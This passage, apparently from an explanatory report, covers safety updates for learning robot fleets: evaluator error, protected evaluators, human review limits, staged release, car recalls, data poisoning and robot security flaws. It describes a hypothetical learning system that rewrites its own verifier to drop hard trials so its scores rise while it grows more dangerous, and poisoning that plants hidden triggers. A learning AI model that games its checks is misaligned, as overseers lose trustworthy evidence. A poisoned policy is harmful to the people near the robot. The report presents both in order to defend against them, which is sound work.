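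Such errors make regressions look smaller than they are. If a judge's error rates are the same for the old and new versions, the measured change in success rate equals the real change multiplied by (2 × balanced accuracy − 1). At a balanced accuracy of 0.77, a fall of 10 percentage points looks like a fall of 5.4. At 0.60, it looks like a fall of 2, which a maker could easily dismiss as noise.

### An evaluator that learning cannot change

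An automatic test can also get weaker if the learning system can change it. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou and colleagues distinguish a verifier from an independent evaluator. The verifier is part of the learning system and selects which changes to keep after each round. The independent evaluator is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that the learning system cannot read, train on or alter.

Suppose a packing robot's verifier approves an update only if the robot stops for a hand in 99% of trials, and the learning system is allowed to revise the verifier to speed up learning. If a revision dropped the hardest trials, in which the hand comes from the side, more updates would pass and scores would rise even as the robot became more dangerous. An independent evaluator that still included those trials would reveal the problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore require the independent evaluator to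 judge any change to the verifier, and they also prevent the learning system from changing the safety rules.

How much this matters depends on how much of the learning process a robot can change. Zhou and colleagues define six levels:

| Level | What the system changes by itself | Where it improves |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing lasting, or only with people correcting or labelling along the way | Not counted |
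| L1 | How it does tasks | On the same task |
| L2 | How it does tasks and how it learns | On the same task |
| L3 | How it does tasks | Across different tasks |
| L4 | How it does tasks and how it learns | Across different tasks |
| L5 | The same as L4, with independent evidence that each revised way of learning produces better improvements than the last | Across different tasks |

Doing a task from a new starting position doesn't count as a different task. A robot that learns to insert a USB plug from one spot and then does it from another has improved on the same task, because it needs the same skills in the same order.

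L5 is recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to improve. To show it, researchers would have to start the old and new learning procedures with the same robot and the same experience, give them equal resources, and find that the new procedure produces the better robot. Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the work they surveyed has shown this in robots.

The levels measure independence and are a poor guide to danger. RECAP, Learning While Deploying and the 96-robot fleet all relied on people to mark outcomes, so they belong at L0 by this definition, but all three deployed unreviewed versions. A robot maker needs a protected evaluator well before its robots can redesign their own learning.

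Even a protected evaluator becomes less informative with repeated use. Suppose a training program produces 20 policies that all succeed 90% of the time, tests each in 120 trials and keeps the one with the highest score. That score will typically be about 95%, with the extra five points due to luck. Zhou and colleagues recommend running final tests on fresh trials or applying a statistical correction for reuse. They also separate the decision to keep a change from the decision to let a robot use it around people. The second decision needs evidence about the whole machine in its intended surroundings.

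### How well people catch faults

Human reviewers face the same statistical limits as automatic tests. A reviewer who watches 120 harmless trials cannot rule out a fault that appears once in 1,000 tasks, and neither can a computer that checks the same trials. Watching 300,000 four-minute recordings would take one person about ten working years, and the reviewer would lose concentration long before finishing.

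The limited evidence on how well people judge automated systems is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check whether a set of formal rules would keep a simulated agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. On average, their answers were correct only 45% of the time. They also tended to approve the rules, so they were more accurate on sound rules than on faulty ones. This is especially worrying for automatic updates within fixed limits, because a mistake in approving the limits would affect every later update.

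Explanations may not help much either. In *ACTER* (2024), people looked at crashes by a learned policy and tried to say which earlier action should have been different. Explanations designed to show how to prevent the crash helped them no more than explanations without that advice. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), 13 graduate students tried to find the event that switched an agent to different behaviour. They knew there was one and chose from four options, whereas someone reviewing a robot doesn't know whether there is a fault to find.

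None of these studies involved experienced engineers reviewing a robot policy before release, and there appears to be no published figure for how many dangerous faults such engineers miss. That figure affects the earlier comparison between a week's delay and a harmful fault, because the comparison counted only faults that review would catch. If reviewers catch half as many as it assumed, the break-even point doubles, and the delay is worthwhile only if one harmful event is at least as bad as 26,800 failed tasks, rather than 13,400.

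People have an advantage when the test itself is wrong. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), five of 200 simulated scenes registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The researchers excluded those scenes and watched the recording of every other claimed success. A program can now apply their one-second rule, but only because a person first questioned the score.

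People can also notice hazards that no test measures. AI systems can notice some of these too, as the hazardous scenes in Google DeepMind's study show, and they can propose far more scenes than a review team could. But their proposals still depend on a standard of what counts as harm. A reviewer can question that standard, or reject an update because of its purpose. For example, a care-home robot might learn to keep residents in their chairs by gently holding their arms. Even if it passed every test of force, speed and task success, a reviewer could still decide that no robot should do this.

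Makers can reserve human reviewers for such judgements. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models label each recording by whether the attempt succeeded. The models agreed 90.1% of the time, and an expert settled the rest. People also checked a tenth of all the recordings, drawn from those on which the models agreed, and reached the same verdict on 97% of them. People therefore judged only about a fifth of the recordings, but a fifth of 300,000 four-minute recordings would still take one person about two working years.

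A reviewer can learn a lot from a much smaller sample. Suppose the pouch update makes the arm swing over the neighbouring bench in one task out of ten, and no test measures where the arm travels between grasps. Someone who watches 50 recordings, which takes a little over three hours, is almost certain to see this happen. An automatic count over thousands of trials can find much rarer events, but only of the kinds it was programmed to count. Reviewers and automatic tests will probably both miss a harm that is rare and that nobody thought to list, so even a version that has passed both checks should go to a few robots first.

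## How a shared update channel spreads both faults and repairs

A version that has passed its tests may still be faulty, and every robot that installs it gets the same fault. Suppose a hospital has ten delivery robots, and each breaks down on 1% of days because of its own worn parts. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that all ten robots break down on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. When one robot stops, the staff can use the others.

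Now suppose the parts never wear out, but the maker sends a new software version every night and 1% of versions stop the robots for a day. Each robot is out of service as often as before, but all ten stop together, so the hospital has no working robots on three or four days a year, and a spare robot running the same version would stop too.

Engineers call the extent of the damage from one failure its "blast radius". Bogle and Corpuz warn that remote deployment and dependence on the cloud both make it larger. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* got their movements from cloud servers, so a server fault could have stopped them all even if no update had been sent.

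### Signatures and spare copies

The maker's first safeguard is to sign the update, using a secret key to compute a signature from the file. Each robot checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered the file, or someone without the secret key produced it, the check fails and the robot refuses to install it. The check confirms where the update came from but doesn't test whether it works, so it can't stop a faulty update that the maker has signed.

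The method used to sign updates may also need replacing during a robot's life. In December 2026, Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* reported that large US technology companies were urging a move to stronger encryption after AI laboratories found new weaknesses. If a robot cannot be updated remotely to check a new kind of signature, a technician would have to visit it.

The second safeguard is to store the new version beside the old one instead of overwriting it. In *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?*, a post on a forum for robot developers, hadiaali described a small fleet whose main computers already update over the air. But somebody has to plug a cable into each robot to update the chips that control its motors and safety functions. Doing this for thirty robots would take a full day.

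One engineer who replied starts the chip once with the new firmware but leaves the old firmware as the default. A command makes the new copy the default only after tests, so a robot with a bad copy returns to the old one when it next powers up. Others advised taking the robot out of service during the update. They also recommended releasing the chip's firmware and the main software as a tested pair, because faults are hard to trace when robots run untested combinations.

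A spare copy of the robot's software protects well against an update that leaves the robot unable to start, but much less against a policy that starts normally, passes a brief self-check and then swings the arm too close to someone's hand.

### Five robots for two days

In a staged release, the maker sends the update to a few robots and waits before sending it to the rest. Suppose an update makes a packing robot harm someone once in 1,000 tasks. The maker tries it on five robots that each do 100 tasks a day, and waits two days. The chance of at least one harmful event is

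1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

where h is the chance of harm per task and n is the number of tasks. Here n is 5 × 100 × 2 = 1,000, so the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The other 37% of such updates pass the trial and go to the whole fleet. If the fleet has 10,000 robots, the result is about 1,000 harmful events a day until the maker withdraws the version.

A second, larger group catches most of the faults that the first group misses, unless the faults are rare. The last column of the table also includes a day's work by 100 more robots.

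| Chance of harm per task | Seen by five robots in two days | Seen by the end of the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% |

A fault in the bottom row would usually reach all 10,000 robots and then harm about ten people a day. Five robots in a fenced packing area could also run for months without showing how they respond when a child grabs the arm.

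In this calculation, the maker discovers the fault because the robot has harmed someone, so staged release limits how many people a bad version hurts but may not protect the first. Staged release is also slow for a fleet that learns continuously. Wang and colleagues' whole live run took four hours, so a maker that waited two days could stage only an occasional version from such a run.

### Noticing a bad version and going back

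Monitoring can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt if the maker also counts near misses. Suppose the arm passes within a few centimetres of a hand ten times for every time it strikes one. The five robots would then almost certainly produce at least one near miss in their 1,000 tasks, and probably about ten. The robots have to record these events, and somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as a near miss. The maker also needs to compare the trial robots with robots still on the old version over the same two days, because a busy holiday week could raise the number of near misses in both groups.

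If the new version looks worse, the maker can roll back to the old one. Bogle and Corpuz rank fast recovery above preventing failures, a common view among engineers who run online services. This makes sense when a failure leaves a robot idle for ten minutes. But a rollback can't undo an injury, so a maker can't rely on fast recovery for faults that hurt people.

Rollback is also harder for a robot that learns. If the maker restores last week's weights but leaves this week's stored memories and skills in place, the robot may run a combination that nobody has tested. The recordings that caused the policy's fault are still on the server, so the next round of training may reintroduce it. And if the same update closed a security hole, rolling it back reopens the hole.

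### Faulty updates in cars

Carmakers in the United States must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so their faulty updates are better documented than those of robot makers. Because most of these cases involve changes that engineers made rather than policies that retrained themselves, they are better evidence about the update channel than about continual learning.

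| Fault that came with an update | Vehicles | From release to the first known sign | From the first sign to a remote correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False emergency braking (Tesla, 2021) | 11,704 | Less than a day | About a day |
| Loss of drive power (Jeep, 2025) | 24,238 | Less than a day | Within a week, as an interim measure |
| Loss of brakes on long descents (Volvo, 2025) | 11,469 | 18 days | 34 days |
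| Driving past stopped school buses (Waymo, 2025) | 3,067 | 33 days | 44 days for the first cars, 56 for the last |

Tesla caught its fault through a limited release. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the company sent the update late on a Saturday to drivers who had early access to its Full Self-Driving software, and reports of false braking arrived the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it restored earlier software or switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. It began sending a corrected version on Monday, and by Friday all but 17 cars had that version or a later one.

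Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but its "limited" first group was larger than most robot fleets. The quick response also caused some drivers to briefly lose a working safety feature.

The fault in Jeep's update was just as easy to notice. *24,000-Plus Jeep Wrangler 4xe PHEVs Recalled for Software Update Issue*, an article on Cars.com, describes owners whose vehicles lost power while driving after an update on 10 October 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) shows that customers began contacting the maker, FCA US, the same day. The company's safety office opened its investigation on 14 October, when NHTSA called to report more than 200 complaints.

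FCA US knew of no accidents, and by 17 October it had stopped the power losses with a change on its own servers. It did not yet have a permanent repair. In a later letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, the company promised to contact them again when one was ready.

Volvo needed longer because its fault appeared only in unusual conditions. In a mode that slows the car when the driver lifts off the accelerator, a driver could lose the brakes after coasting downhill for at least a minute and a half without touching the pedal. Volvo's first filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), dates the software to 25 April. In an amended filing, Volvo reported receiving the first complaint on 13 May and reproducing the fault on 11 June. It launched the recall repair on 16 June, 52 days after the release. The earlier comparison of delay and harm assumed two days. Volvo knew of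 three related accidents, none with injuries.

The faulty brake software had arrived as a remote safety repair for failing rear-view cameras. By 15 July, about 1,000 of the 11,469 cars still lacked the second repair, and NHTSA issued a public warning urging their owners to install it. A maker can release a correction in a day but still wait weeks for owners to install it.

The Waymo fault most resembles what might go wrong with a retrained policy. Waymo's driverless cars already had a feature for making way for buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The new predictions sometimes triggered the old feature while a car was waiting for a school bus, and the car drove on past the flashing red lights. Tests of the prediction software alone could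 easily have missed this, because the danger came from its interaction with a feature that had been harmless before.

Waymo did not deploy the release broadly until mid-September, and the first event it knows of occurred on 22 September, so the earlier weeks of more limited use had not exposed the fault. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all the affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions.

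In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had been adequate, because most of the school-bus incidents reported to the agency had happened after every car had received it. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo told reporters that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The accident investigator NTSB is also examining incidents in Austin, including two from January 2026. NHTSA's inquiry is meant to establish whether some of the later incidents had a different cause.

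### Poisoned recordings

None of these faults involved an attacker. A fleet that learns from its own recordings is also vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker adds misleading recordings to the training data so that the policy learns something harmful. Every later step can still work as intended, with the maker's own server training the policy, the maker signing it, and every robot accepting it.

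Poisoning can make a policy worse at everything, which ordinary tests should detect. It can also teach the policy to behave well except when a particular object or scene appears. A tester who doesn't know about that object or scene has no reason to include it in a trial, and a staged release will reveal the problem only if one of the first robots encounters it. When sites pool their recordings, a bad recording from one site can affect robots at all the others.

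Even genuine recordings can do damage if the training program selects poorly among them. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the phone-packing policy got worse after training on all the fleet's successes equally. The matching method that avoided this favours successes that resemble a recent failure, so a harmful recording marked as a success could gain influence if it resembled one too.

A maker can reduce the risk by checking which robot each recording came from and limiting how much any one site contributes. It can also keep a list of the recordings used to train each version. After an attack, deleting a bad recording doesn't remove what the policy has already learned from it, so the maker has to use the list to find the last version trained without that recording, return to it and train again.

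### Security flaws in homes and workplaces

An attacker may not need to tamper with the training data if the robots or their servers are insecure. Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026) reported that in early 2026 a developer trying to steer his own DJI Romo robot vacuum found he could access about 7,000 others. He could see live camera feeds and floor plans from strangers' homes. He reported the flaw, and DJI sent out fixes on 8 and 10 February, according to Dagens' *They paid $2,000 — then their robot vacuum could spy on them*. DJI had identified the problem in late January, about two weeks earlier. Owners did not have to do anything to get the fixes, but at least one other flaw was still under review.

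The central server that had exposed all the vacuums also allowed DJI to protect them all at once. Repairs are slower when the flaw is in the robot itself. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed flaws in Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid robot that gave an intruder full control of it. According to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a takeover could also spread from one robot to another nearby, though Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room.

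Unitree fixed the part of the problem in its cloud service in July. It also prepared patches for most of the flaws in the robot, but SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) found no confirmed firmware release that owners could install to be safe. The number of affected robots is not public.

Owners of Shark robot vacuums have also had to wait for a patch. A flaw in the vacuums' cloud service affected millions of devices and was still unpatched when Mirchandani (2026) reported it in July in *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*. A patch exists for a critical flaw in Universal Robots' factory arms, but as TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* points out, it protects only the arms on which somebody installs it.

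Researchers found these flaws, and the reports describe no injuries. Modern Robotics considers the practical risk to most British households small. But a flaw that exposes a vacuum's camera would be more serious in a machine with arms strong enough to lift a person, and its owner would want the repair quickly.

### The risk of refusing updates

The update channel can also remove, within hours, hazards that might otherwise last for years. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a creek. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) also reports that another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the city 16 days earlier.

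On the day of the second incident, Waymo restricted all 3,791 of its driverless cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It changed their maps and weather controls to keep them off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. The company was still developing a permanent repair in May. Similarly, it had no remedy in November for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, so it stopped using freeways altogether, after California had barred its cars from them (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). In both cases Waymo restricted the cars before it had a permanent repair, as supporters of freezing suggest.

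Honda's recall of 635,808 cars shows how a repair is delivered without remote updates. A software error can shut off the cars' power steering, and each owner has to take the car to a dealer for new software, according to WOWO's *Honda Recalls More Than 635,000 Vehicles Over Power Steering Defect* (2026). Honda planned to start mailing letters on 14 December 2026. A remote update could have delivered the new software faster, but it would not have shortened the investigation. Honda received its first report in November 2021, and its supplier identified the failure only in August 2025.

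The European Union is beginning to require that manufacturers be able to repair products in this way. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements that connect to a network, which includes nearly every commercial robot sold there. (Cars have separate rules, among them UN Regulation 156.) Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any security flaws that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027, their products must also be able to receive security updates, normally for at least five years.

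A maker therefore can't satisfy the law by selling a robot that never changes. An owner who refuses every update isn't safe, because the robot keeps its existing faults while attackers learn more about them. One update caused the Volvo owners' brake fault, and they needed another to fix it.

However, the Act does not oblige anyone to accept a newly trained policy. It requires makers to deliver security updates separately from new functions where this is technically feasible. A hospital could then fix a vulnerability in its robots' network software immediately and keep the policy its staff already know until people have reviewed the next one. If the maker combines the two updates, the hospital cannot refuse the untested policy without leaving the vulnerability unfixed.
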